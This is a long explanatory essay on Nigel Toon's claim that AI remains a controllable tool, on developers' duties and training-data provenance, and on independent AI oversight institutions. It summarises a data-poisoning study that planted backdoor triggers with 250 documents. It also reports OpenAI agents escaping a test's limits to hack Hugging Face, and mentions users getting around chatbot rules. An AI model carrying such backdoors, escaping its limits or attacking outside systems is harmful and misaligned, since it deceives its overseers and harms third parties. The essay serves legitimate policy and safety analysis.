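# Nigel Toon on keeping AI controllable and trustworthy

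## Nigel Toon's case that AI is a tool under human control

Nigel Toon is a British engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Graphcore, a Bristol company that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In *How AI Thinks* (2024), a book for general readers, and in essays and interviews from around the same time, he argues that AI is a tool and that people can keep it under control if they govern the companies and individuals who build and use it. Many AI safety researchers doubt that this is enough, because they think the systems themselves may be hard to control, even for a careful company under good rules.

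### Toon and Graphcore

Toon has spent most of his working life in the chip business. *Nigel Toon*, a profile by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme that lists him as an associate, says he worked for 13 years at the chipmaker Altera and then co-founded Icera, which made modem chips for 3G phones. Nvidia bought Icera in 2011 for $435 million. Toon went on to run two more chip companies, Picochip and XMOS. Graphcore spent two years inside XMOS before becoming a separate company in 2016. In *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*, Toon (2026) recalls that Graphcore began at a pub lunch with Simon Knowles, his co-founder, in Bath in January 2012.

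Most AI runs on graphics processing units, a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. Graphcore's alternative, the intelligence processing unit, is designed only for AI. The first version had over 1,200 processor cores working in parallel, and the designers fitted as much memory as they could onto the chip, which speeds up access to data and saves energy. Investors valued the company at $2.77 billion at the end of 2020, but its revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million, against a loss of $205 million. By 2023 Graphcore had cut a fifth of its staff and needed new funding, as Coulter reports in *Japan's SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*.

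The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024. Toon would not disclose the price, but told journalists that the rumoured $500 million was inaccurate and that he had made some money from the deal, according to TechCrunch's *SoftBank acquires UK AI chipmaker Graphcore* (2024). Some former employees' shares became worthless. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) cites unnamed sources who said SoftBank paid less than the nearly $700 million investors had put in. Graphcore was still part of SoftBank on 31 July 2026, when Toon stepped down as executive chair. He has since co-founded BlankPage Capital, a venture capital firm that backs chip and AI companies.

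Toon had a financial interest in the spread of AI when he wrote the book, and he still does. He has been open about this. In UKTN's *Getting AI safety right* (2023), he said Graphcore was the "seller of the picks and shovels" in the AI revolution. Such a supplier does well when more people build AI, whichever of them succeed, so public comfort with AI is good for its business. Graphcore was also a small challenger in a market where, as Toon put it, Nvidia had almost a monopoly, which is relevant to his distrust of rules that the biggest technology companies help to write. His financial interest is a good reason to look for the argument behind each of his reassurances.

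### What the book sets out to do

*How AI Thinks* came out in February 2024. Clarke reports in *Graphcore's CEO Nigel Toon authors AI book, goes on the road* that Toon said on LinkedIn he wrote it to address a lack of understanding of AI and the fear that results. He intended it for curious readers with no background in mathematics.

The book has three parts. Part 1 is a history of the technology, from the first electronic computers through semiconductors to the language models behind ChatGPT, with a chapter on Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Toon tells the reader at the outset that this history will help explain why AI "is not going to run out of control". Part 2 compares machine and human intelligence, and discusses consciousness and the possibility of a machine that surpasses its makers. Part 3 covers AI's uses in education, healthcare and the environment, then its risks,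 then "responsible AI" and the controls Toon thinks society needs.

### Programming and training

Toon's argument depends on the difference between two ways of getting a computer to do something. The older way is to program it. As a teenager, Toon built a computer from a kit and, to save money, left out the chip that held the basic operating software. When he switched it on, nothing happened. He had to write instructions to put something on the screen, then more to check the keyboard for a pressed key and display the matching character. The computer did only what he had spelled out, "step by excruciating step".

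Nobody has managed to spell out how to recognise a cat in this way. Cats sit, stretch, hide behind chairs and appear as cartoons, so any list of rules about ears and whiskers soon fails. AI developers instead train a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are usually set at random to start with. They feed in a picture labelled "cat", and the network produces a guess, which is useless at first. A procedure then measures the error and shifts each parameter very slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a great many pictures, the guesses are good, even for cats that were not in the training pictures.

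A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns the same way from text, by repeatedly predicting the next word. GPT-3, on which OpenAI originally based ChatGPT, had about 175 billion parameters. Developers usually add a later stage in which people or other programs score the model's answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

People write the layout of the network, the training procedure and the scoring, and they choose the training data, which is the text, images and other material the system learns from. They do not write the final values of the parameters, and they cannot tell what the system will do just by looking at 175 billion numbers.

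### From data to a tool

Toon describes learning as a chain. A photograph on a phone is only a set of coloured dots, which he calls data. When someone tells a small child, "This is a cat", that description is context, and data plus context gives information. After several cats, the child generalises and links the pieces of information into knowledge. Toon calls it intelligence when the child uses that knowledge to pick out a cat in the street. He believes animals, plants and even single cells go through the same process, and that AI systems now do too.

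In *AI Safety Summit*, an essay for the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, Toon (2023) writes that an AI system learns by "a method, created by humans". The system's capability depends on the quality of that method and on the breadth and quality of the information. A system may sometimes appear to have human attributes, but Toon regards these as only outcomes of the method. He concludes that people should neither read human behaviour into the machine nor blame it. He places responsibility on developers and on deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, and argues that regulation should aim at them. He would begin with a professional duty to "first do no harm", modelled on medicine.

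Toon concludes that AI is a tool, like flint blades, ploughs and steam engines. In his view, AI adds to human intelligence as engines added to human strength, and people decide what both are for. He generally uses "control" to mean this authority over what AI is built for and how it is used.

The argument is strong on the question of blame. If a bank's AI system refuses loans unfairly, it makes little sense to blame the software instead of the bank. It is harder to show from the same premises that humans control AI, because the learning method they choose doesn't fully determine what a system learns. In several of Toon's own examples, developers chose the method and still got behaviour they did not want. ChatGPT makes up facts and presents them with complete confidence. OpenAI gave it rules against helping with illegal acts, but users soon shared prompts that got round them. An experimental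 Meta chatbot told the BBC that Mark Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money". Toon's car occasionally reads a 30 mph sign as 80.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and the term also covers research on how to do this. Toon touches on it once in the Bletchley essay, where he writes that regulation "cannot rely on the AI controlling itself", though he grants that some methods can help. He treats these methods as an extra, but alignment researchers see them as central to the problem, since authority over a system's purpose is worth less if nobody can reliably give the system that purpose.

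In the introduction, Toon writes that AI, like any machine, "is under our control". A few pages later, he calls it a tool that "can be kept firmly under human control" and promises to discuss the controls this will take. The second claim is easier to defend, and it is the only one that gives his proposals a purpose. It also fits his comparison with steam power, since early boilers often exploded until decades of engineering and inspection made them safe. Whether the same approach will work for AI depends on whether its failures are small and visible enough for people to learn from them.

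### Why Toon thinks people are afraid

Friends, doctors, politicians and members of the royal family have asked Toon about AI, and many told him that it scares them. He argues that "our lack of understanding leads us to fear the machine." He also points to the "uncanny valley", an effect that the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori identified. People warm to a robot or a cartoon as it becomes more like a person, then recoil when the likeness is close but not quite right. Toon recounts that children at early test screenings of *Shrek* cried at a Princess Fiona who looked too lifelike. He suspects that films about sentient machines seizing power play on the same unease, and he hopes the unease will fade as people learn what AI is.

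This plausibly explains the fears people voice at dinner parties, but it explains less well the views of those who know the technology best. Toon complains of "supposed experts" with strong opinions about the dangers, yet he lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun among the leading figures he has met. Both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI. Both understand the technology well, but Hinton has warned publicly since 2023 that AI could escape human control, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly overblown.

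### Good's intelligence explosion

In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument that AI could surpass its makers. Gizmodo notes that discussions of the subject rarely leave it out. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

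Toon also calls this a singularity and devotes two chapters to it, one titled "An Ultra-Intelligent Machine". In 2022 his company, Graphcore, announced plans for a computer named after Good that would run models with more parameters than the human brain has synapses.

How capable the machines become depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If every machine designs a successor 50% better than itself, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the first machine. But if improvements get harder to find, so that the gain halves each time from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, the machines never become even two and a half times as capable as the first, however long the process runs. Good's argument shows that each improvement could lead to another, but not which of these patterns the improvements would follow.

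Toon thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He counts it among "hypothetical Doomsday scenarios" and promises good reasons for optimism. Goodreads reviewers of *How AI Thinks* describe the same conclusion, and one adds that Toon sees the danger in people using AI for bad ends. In his introduction, he supports his view by arguing that AI is a tool, but this does not answer Good's argument. Good's reasoning does not require a machine to break free of anything, since a machine that faithfully followed a human method at every step could still design a better machine. An answer to Good would have to show that the gains would shrink, or that people would be able and willing to stop the process.

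Others have argued more directly that the gains would be too slow. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence can grow fast enough to produce a singularity, and holds that such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than it has, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who has written a book on threats to humanity's survival, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". Serious thinkers therefore share Toon's conclusion, but not his confidence that humans have the matter safely under control.

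Toon is firmer about consciousness. He writes that computing machines "certainly don't fall in love", and he told Byrne, in an interview for *Who Knows What You Are Thinking*, that AI is a long way from replicating the complexities of consciousness and the human brain. He may well be right, but whether people can control AI doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and nobody supposes that it wanted to win. An unconscious machine can be better than people at a task, and Good's argument applies as long as that task is designing machines.

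### How critics and readers received the book

Reviewers mostly liked the book as an introduction. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, as quoted by Toon's literary agency, David Higham, found it "brisk and well-grounded" and wrote of how AI "may (we hope) be controlled". Hunt (2024), in *A fascinating tale of how AI grew* for the *Evening Standard*, wrote that few books were more timely. Flaherty, in *How AI Thinks brings AI to the people*, called it a sensible, easy read but said it lacks depth in some areas and leaves out key research on bias. On Goodreads, 176 of 314 ratings were four or five stars. Several readers said the book had calmed them. Another enjoyed its optimism but was not sure that Toon had "convincingly made the case". The most detailed critic called its tone "breezily reassuring" and thought that reassurance from someone in Toon's position in the industry might have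 the opposite effect.

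## Duties on developers: ethics, training data and responsibility for harm

Toon thinks regulation should bind developers and deployers, and he sets out specific duties. In the Bletchley essay, he says developers have an ethical duty to avoid harm and a technical duty to build secure systems on good data. In 2024, he also called for clearer warnings about personal data and a ban on deepfakes.

### First do no harm

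Toon would write the principle "first do no harm" into global AI standards and have it taught in computer science and AI courses. Developers who kept to it would earn "accolades and rewards", including awards with worldwide prestige. The public would rely on AI experts to report wrongdoing by their peers, as it already relies on doctors to do. Toon thinks this could start soon. Leading researchers and companies already form a close-knit community, so he expects an awards system to be much easier to set up than common regulations across countries, which remain his ultimate goal.

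The comparison with medicine leaves out licensing, which gives medical ethics much of its force. A doctor whose colleagues report serious wrongdoing can lose the licence to practise, but an AI engineer has no such licence. Toon names no penalty for breaking the standard, and missing out on an award is a mild one for somebody whose employer pays well for an early launch. Reporting wrongdoing is also harder for engineers. A doctor can complain to a regulator that doesn't run the hospital, while an engineer who reports a colleague will often be reporting a decision by the company that employs them both. The independent institutions Toon proposes might hear such complaints, but he gives them no power to bar anyone from the field.

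The principle also needs more detail. A surgeon knows who the patient is, but a chatbot has millions of users, and a feature that helps most of them may hurt a few. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, the surgeon Suskind (2025) drafted a more specific pledge, which she calls the Hinton Oath. Engineers would promise, among other things, to name the sources of their training data and never to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. The oath gives clearer guidance, but it still sets no penalty for engineers who break it.

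### Licences for AI engineers

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma takes the same medical comparison much further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would train to a common standard, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical rules. Professional tribunals would investigate complaints from colleagues or the public, and an engineer guilty of malpractice could lose their livelihood. Sharma hopes this threat would also help engineers stand up to their employers, since they could cite the malpractice rules when refusing an order to rush a product.

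Her main example is the Covid pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients or predict the course of their illness. One review she cites examined 731 systems and found only five that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another found none of 62 fit for clinical use. Hospitals used some of these tools anyway, and one team boasted of 1,300 patient screenings a day at sixteen hospitals. Reviewers attributed the failures to basic errors in training and testing. Malpractice law handles such errors well, because a competent colleague would have avoided them.

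It deals less well with faults that nobody in the field knows how to prevent. A malpractice tribunal asks what a competent professional would have done, and when ChatGPT first came out, no competent professional could have stopped it making things up. Sharma notes that even developers cannot say exactly how a finished system reaches its decisions. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and they have not agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that the field needs a profession for this very reason, since a profession would force engineers to agree. She is probably right about data handling and testing, where good practice exists and companies skip it, but research would have to come before standards for how the most advanced systems behave.

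Licences could also conflict with Toon's aim of letting new companies challenge today's AI leaders, because licensing boards in other occupations have sometimes protected their members from competition. Sharma accepts that risk and tries to design a licensing system that avoids it. Toon's awards avoid it only because they are not binding.

### Good data and recorded data

Toon covers developers' technical duty in one sentence of the Bletchley essay. They should work in a way that is "secure-by-design", which means planning for attacks from the start, and make sure that training data is robust, unbiased and not vulnerable to attack.

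These are qualities of the data, while provenance is a record of where the data came from and what people did to it. A developer can have either without the other. A hospital could document every scan in a training set and still have scans from only one ethnic group, or it could assemble a well-balanced collection that nobody could trace. Toon asks for the qualities, but he does not ask for provenance records in the Bletchley essay or in his 2024 interview with Marshwood Vale Magazine.

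Records of training data would make his demand easier to enforce. An inspector can ask where a batch of text came from and who changed it, but can't certify that billions of web pages contain nothing harmful. Many developers would struggle to answer such questions. The ODI, a British institute that works on data policy, cites a Washington Post investigation which found that many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material in it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, says that the major developers also keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

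Poor records also create a security problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists weak provenance among the main vulnerabilities at the data-gathering stage. One danger it describes is that if AI-written text goes back into training data without a label, errors and traces of old attacks can reinforce themselves in later models.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

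Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material there, hoping that a developer will train a system on it and the system will misbehave. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they learn from the most text.

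Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This kind of hidden trigger, called a backdoor, is hard to find by ordinary testing because the model otherwise behaves normally.

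A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text was 0.00016% of the training data. The team found the same pattern in a later stage of training, where they planted examples that taught an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples a hundredfold made little difference.

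The result is worrying, but gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the largest model tested was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for bigger models or more harmful behaviour. The team also did not check whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release.

They did not test provenance records either, so one can only infer what such records would have caught. Good records would show the odd source if the planted documents all came from one contractor, and integrity checks would show if someone had altered a dataset after the developer collected it. A developer who discovered a backdoor could also use the records to trace the documents behind it, find everything else from the same source and retrain without that material.

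Records would do much less against an attacker who published 250 web pages and waited. The log would correctly list each page as coming from the public web on a certain date. Trusting only reputable sites would not fully prevent this. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. Somebody has to examine the content or test the finished model to catch pages like these. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) calls provenance and integrity checks a critical defence but describes preventing poisoning in large training runs as an open problem.

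In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley draws a bolder conclusion from the same experiment. He wants Britain to treat provenance as national infrastructure, and points out that the country has no standard for what counts as a trusted training dataset and no single body in charge of the problem. Both complaints are reasonable. He goes too far when he says developers cannot filter out poison later, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. But Toon's demand for data that is "not vulnerable to attacks" would be very hard to meet with any current method, whereas developers can fulfil a duty to keep good records.

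### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the EU requirement, which is part of the AI Act. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026) describe California's requirement.

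| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025; developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 | 1 January 2026, for systems released since 2022 |
| Detail | A compulsory template, including the top 10% of web domains scraped (fewer for small firms) | A "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, with no set level of detail |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on users' interactions with its products | Whether the data includes personal information |
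| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own; the state would probably use its unfair competition law |

The European law requires more and has much stronger penalties, but developers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although several had released updated models since the duty began. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, which may explain the delay.

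In California, OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries early, but in very general terms. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad sources such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data. Elon Musk's xAI sued instead. It argues that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty still applies.

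Sokhansanj thinks the existing summaries weaken xAI's case, since OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty. But outsiders can learn little about safety from a summary vague enough to protect every trade secret. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and that without transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a company has removed it. They could not tell from the broad categories in OpenAI's summary.

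Neither law is likely to expose 250 planted pages. Pages on obscure sites would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains listed under the European law, and California does not require a list of individual works. The European summary mainly serves people with rights in the data, such as copyright holders. Publishing a much more detailed list could show attackers which sites to target. For security, developers would do better to keep full records and open them to an inspector in confidence.

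### Warnings, deepfakes and lawsuits

In 2024 Toon told Marshwood Vale Magazine that websites should be clearer about cookies, and that social media companies, search engines and shopping sites should give better warnings about how they may use data on their customers' activities. These changes would help people who read the warnings and have a real alternative, but they would also shift some of the work onto users, which partly conflicts with his principle that the duty should fall on companies.

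He was firmer about deepfakes, which he thinks should obviously be illegal. In these, someone takes another person's image or a video of them speaking and changes the message. He found private messages a harder case, because somebody would have to read them all to decide which were harmful, and he asked whether people want Elon Musk or their elected representatives to do that.

The EU has since amended its AI Act to ban "nudification" apps, deepfake tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, from 2 December 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The ban is narrower than Toon's proposal, since it does not cover a faked speech. It also somewhat weakens his view that people decide what a tool is for, because an app built to make fake nudes of strangers has hardly any innocent use, and lawmakers can reasonably ban the product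 itself. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so lawmakers evidently found it easier to ban one plainly harmful product than to enforce general duties of care on everyone else.

US states are testing developers' responsibility in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

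These suits follow Toon's principle closely, since they blame the company rather than the machine. A court can decide whether OpenAI misled the public without working out why the model gave a particular answer. Sharma warns that people who sue technology companies have rarely won, but state attorneys general have more money and stronger legal powers than a bereaved family. If the attorneys general win, developers will have a financial reason to test their products more carefully and promise less, but they will still need to find a reliable way to stop a model from encouraging a delusion.

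## Independent institutions and who should write the rules

Toon begins the Bletchley essay by warning about technology leaders who say "regulate me, regulate me". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for regulation in May 2023, when he asked US senators for an agency to license the most capable models. Toon would rather have an independent institution that advises governments across borders, helps set standards and investigates failures.

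### When technology leaders ask for rules

Toon argues that governments lack the skills to write good AI rules, so they may end up relying on the same leaders who asked for them. He expects the result to be opaque rules that keep new companies out. Rules can do this without singling out any company, because compliance may cost a small firm as much as a large one. A compulsory test costing $3 million would have exceeded Graphcore's entire revenue for 2022 but been a negligible expense for Nvidia. Toon had an obvious interest in making this argument because Graphcore competed with Nvidia, but the same cost would be a greater burden for any small company.

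In AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, a researcher named West describes another way for companies to shape rules. She says OpenAI asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. That supports Toon's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation, but it complicates his fear that rules will hurt newcomers. A rule that covers only the most powerful models applies to today's leaders first and exempts most start-ups.

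Britain has hired AI experts since Toon wrote, though some of its advisers have left to work for AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. The committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister.

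In the United States, companies have also used their influence to weaken rules. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. President Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The review is also voluntary. This is the opposite of the barrier Toon predicted, but he was right about transparency. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates complained that the review process was confidential and urged Trump to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing in early November. New companies can't easily prepare for the review without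 seeing its terms.

### The institution Toon proposes

Others had already called for an expert body to tell governments what AI can do. Toon wants one that would also help describe suitable regulation, then set and maintain standards. It would encourage new tools for testing whether AI systems are robust and comply with the rules. He says AI needs bodies like those in medicine and aviation that maintain testing standards and investigate accidents.

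The institution would need the highest level of technical expertise, and governments and the technology industry would both sponsor it. It would work across borders, with links to intergovernmental bodies, so that no government's rules simply served its local companies. Toon also wants it to leave room for small competitors, respecting what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction", in which new firms displace old ones. He suggests basing it in Britain, partly because the country has a growing number of AI safety companies. Those companies are also a local commercial interest, so basing it there would be an early test of whether it could avoid simply serving local companies.

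Toon does not say who would appoint the institution's leaders, whether it could demand a company's records, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. His three models differ on these points.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of governments whose volunteer scientists assess published climate research. Toon wants to go further because the IPCC does no research of its own and sets no standards. A similar body for AI could give governments a shared account of the evidence, but it would have less access to that evidence. Climate scientists publish most of what they know, while a few companies hold much of the important evidence about AI. The IPCC's major assessments also take years, and a new AI model may be out of date within months.

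Air-accident investigators are the best model for handling failures. They have a legal right to the wreckage and flight recorders, they publish what went wrong, and an international convention settles which countries take part. They don't write the safety rules, and in the 1970s the US Congress separated its investigators from the transport department so that they could criticise the department freely. An AI institution that investigated failures under its own standards would be judging its own work. Toon sometimes writes of several institutions, and it would be safer to have one set the standards and another investigate failures. Air investigators also leave blame to the courts, which encourages people to talk, so holding developers responsible, as Toon wants, would need a separate process.

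Access would again be the main difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah had to ask the minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. The records of what happened, the equivalent of a flight recorder, were on computers that private companies controlled.

Toon argues that independent central banks help economies succeed because people trust them, and that AI will need trusted independent institutions too. Central banks' independence rests on law, which typically gives officials fixed terms and a defined goal, so that a minister cannot order an interest-rate cut before an election. The public can also check their results. Anyone can see when the Bank of England misses its 2% inflation target, for example, but there is no equivalent number for AI safety. The European Central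 Bank shows that an independent institution can work across borders, though creating it took a treaty.

### Whether industry money would spoil it

An institution that depends on technology companies for money may hesitate to criticise them. Toon replies that companies have a commercial interest in supporting such institutions and keeping them independent, since customers need to trust AI before they will use it widely.

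This is true of the industry as a whole, but each company would gain even more from a lenient judgement on its own products. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage investments they were selling, and could switch to a more lenient agency. All the banks benefited from trusted ratings, but many still shopped for favourable ones. Their freedom to choose which agency to pay did more damage than the payment itself. Britain's financial regulators also get their funding from the firms they supervise, but the fees are compulsory and a firm can't pick a different regulator. Toon's institution would be much safer with a levy of this kind than with voluntary sponsorship.

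Anthropic has run into the same difficulty. In September 2026, it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that each firm plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and admits that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want the public reassured.

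### Who should police private messages

Expertise does not settle who has the right to make the rules. Toon raised that question when he asked Marshwood Vale Magazine whether Elon Musk or elected representatives should decide which private messages are harmful. Owners of messaging apps argue that looking inside messages would break their customers' trust. Toon adds that the answer depends on each country's values and law. In his account, people in China rely on their leaders to keep them safe, while people raised with "Christian values" expect to think independently. The contrast is sweeping, but he also sees the danger in the Chinese approach for anyone who speaks against the state.

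An elected government has a better claim than Musk because voters can remove it. But neither needs to read everyone's messages. Parliament can write the law, and a court can authorise a search of a particular suspect's messages, leaving everyone else's alone. Toon's global institution could not do this job because Britain and China would not agree on what people may say to their friends, though they might agree on a test of whether an AI system can break into a power station.

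### The fear of falling behind

Toon writes that the biggest "existential risk" companies and countries may face is falling behind in the race to develop and use AI. He means missing out on what he expects to be the largest economic gains any technology has yet delivered. AI safety researchers usually reserve the phrase "existential risk" for threats to humanity's survival. Toon has also warned of "a century of humiliation" for Britain and the rest of Europe unless they invest more in developing technology, according to Sumability's *Europe risks 'century of humiliation' in tech race without more investment*. That phrase usually refers to China's domination by foreign powers from the 1840s.

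For a company, the danger is real. Toon told Tech Monitor that he had no intention of letting Graphcore fall into foreign ownership and was aiming for a stock-market listing, but SoftBank later bought the firm. A country has more ways to recover because it can buy AI systems from abroad and still benefit from them, though it then depends on foreign suppliers.

Toon admits that countries and companies may race ahead so fast that "negative issues" come to light only later, and he proposes strong, independent institutes as protection. But the fear of falling behind also makes such institutes harder to build. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed a White House ceremony for the order on AI oversight because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Any government that agrees with Toon about the biggest risk has a reason to do the same. Common rules that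 covered every important rival would ease the problem, because nobody would fall behind by obeying them.

### What exists in late 2026

Several bodies now do parts of the job Toon described. They differ in their independence from developers, their power to investigate and their reach across borders.

| | Independence | Power to investigate | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Tests models before release, if developers agree | Tests foreign companies' models |
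| International AI Safety Report | Outside experts, with advisers from many governments | None; reviews existing evidence | More than 30 countries |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR takes no payment; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR has employee-like access; Anthropic can redact | One company |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI approves its staff | OpenAI decides on access and can request redactions | One company |
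| White House accord auditors | Each company hires its own | Depends on what each company agrees | Six American companies |

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest to what Toon wanted, since it has technical experts and does not depend on the industry for money. In December, the government said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). It will also publish details of new international technical standards for discussion. But Britain has not made such testing compulsory. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model for British testing. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that Britain has neither America's direct influence over the AI industry nor the EU's power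 to shape markets. They propose a British regulator for the most advanced AI development. A regulator could at least make testing a condition of selling in Britain, though a company might launch elsewhere first.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest equivalent to the IPCC for AI. It grew out of the Bletchley summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to its second edition in February 2026. It has the widest reach of the five, but it makes no policy recommendations and carries no power to inspect companies.

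Evaluators working inside companies see much more. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR then disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

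In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but not all its reasons. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so one evaluator can work across rival firms when they all agree.

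Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic weakens the charge that it is too friendly to criticise the company, but its access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce, one of four outside groups that OpenAI chose, says its six-week pilot is not comparable. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research, another of the four, cannot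 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

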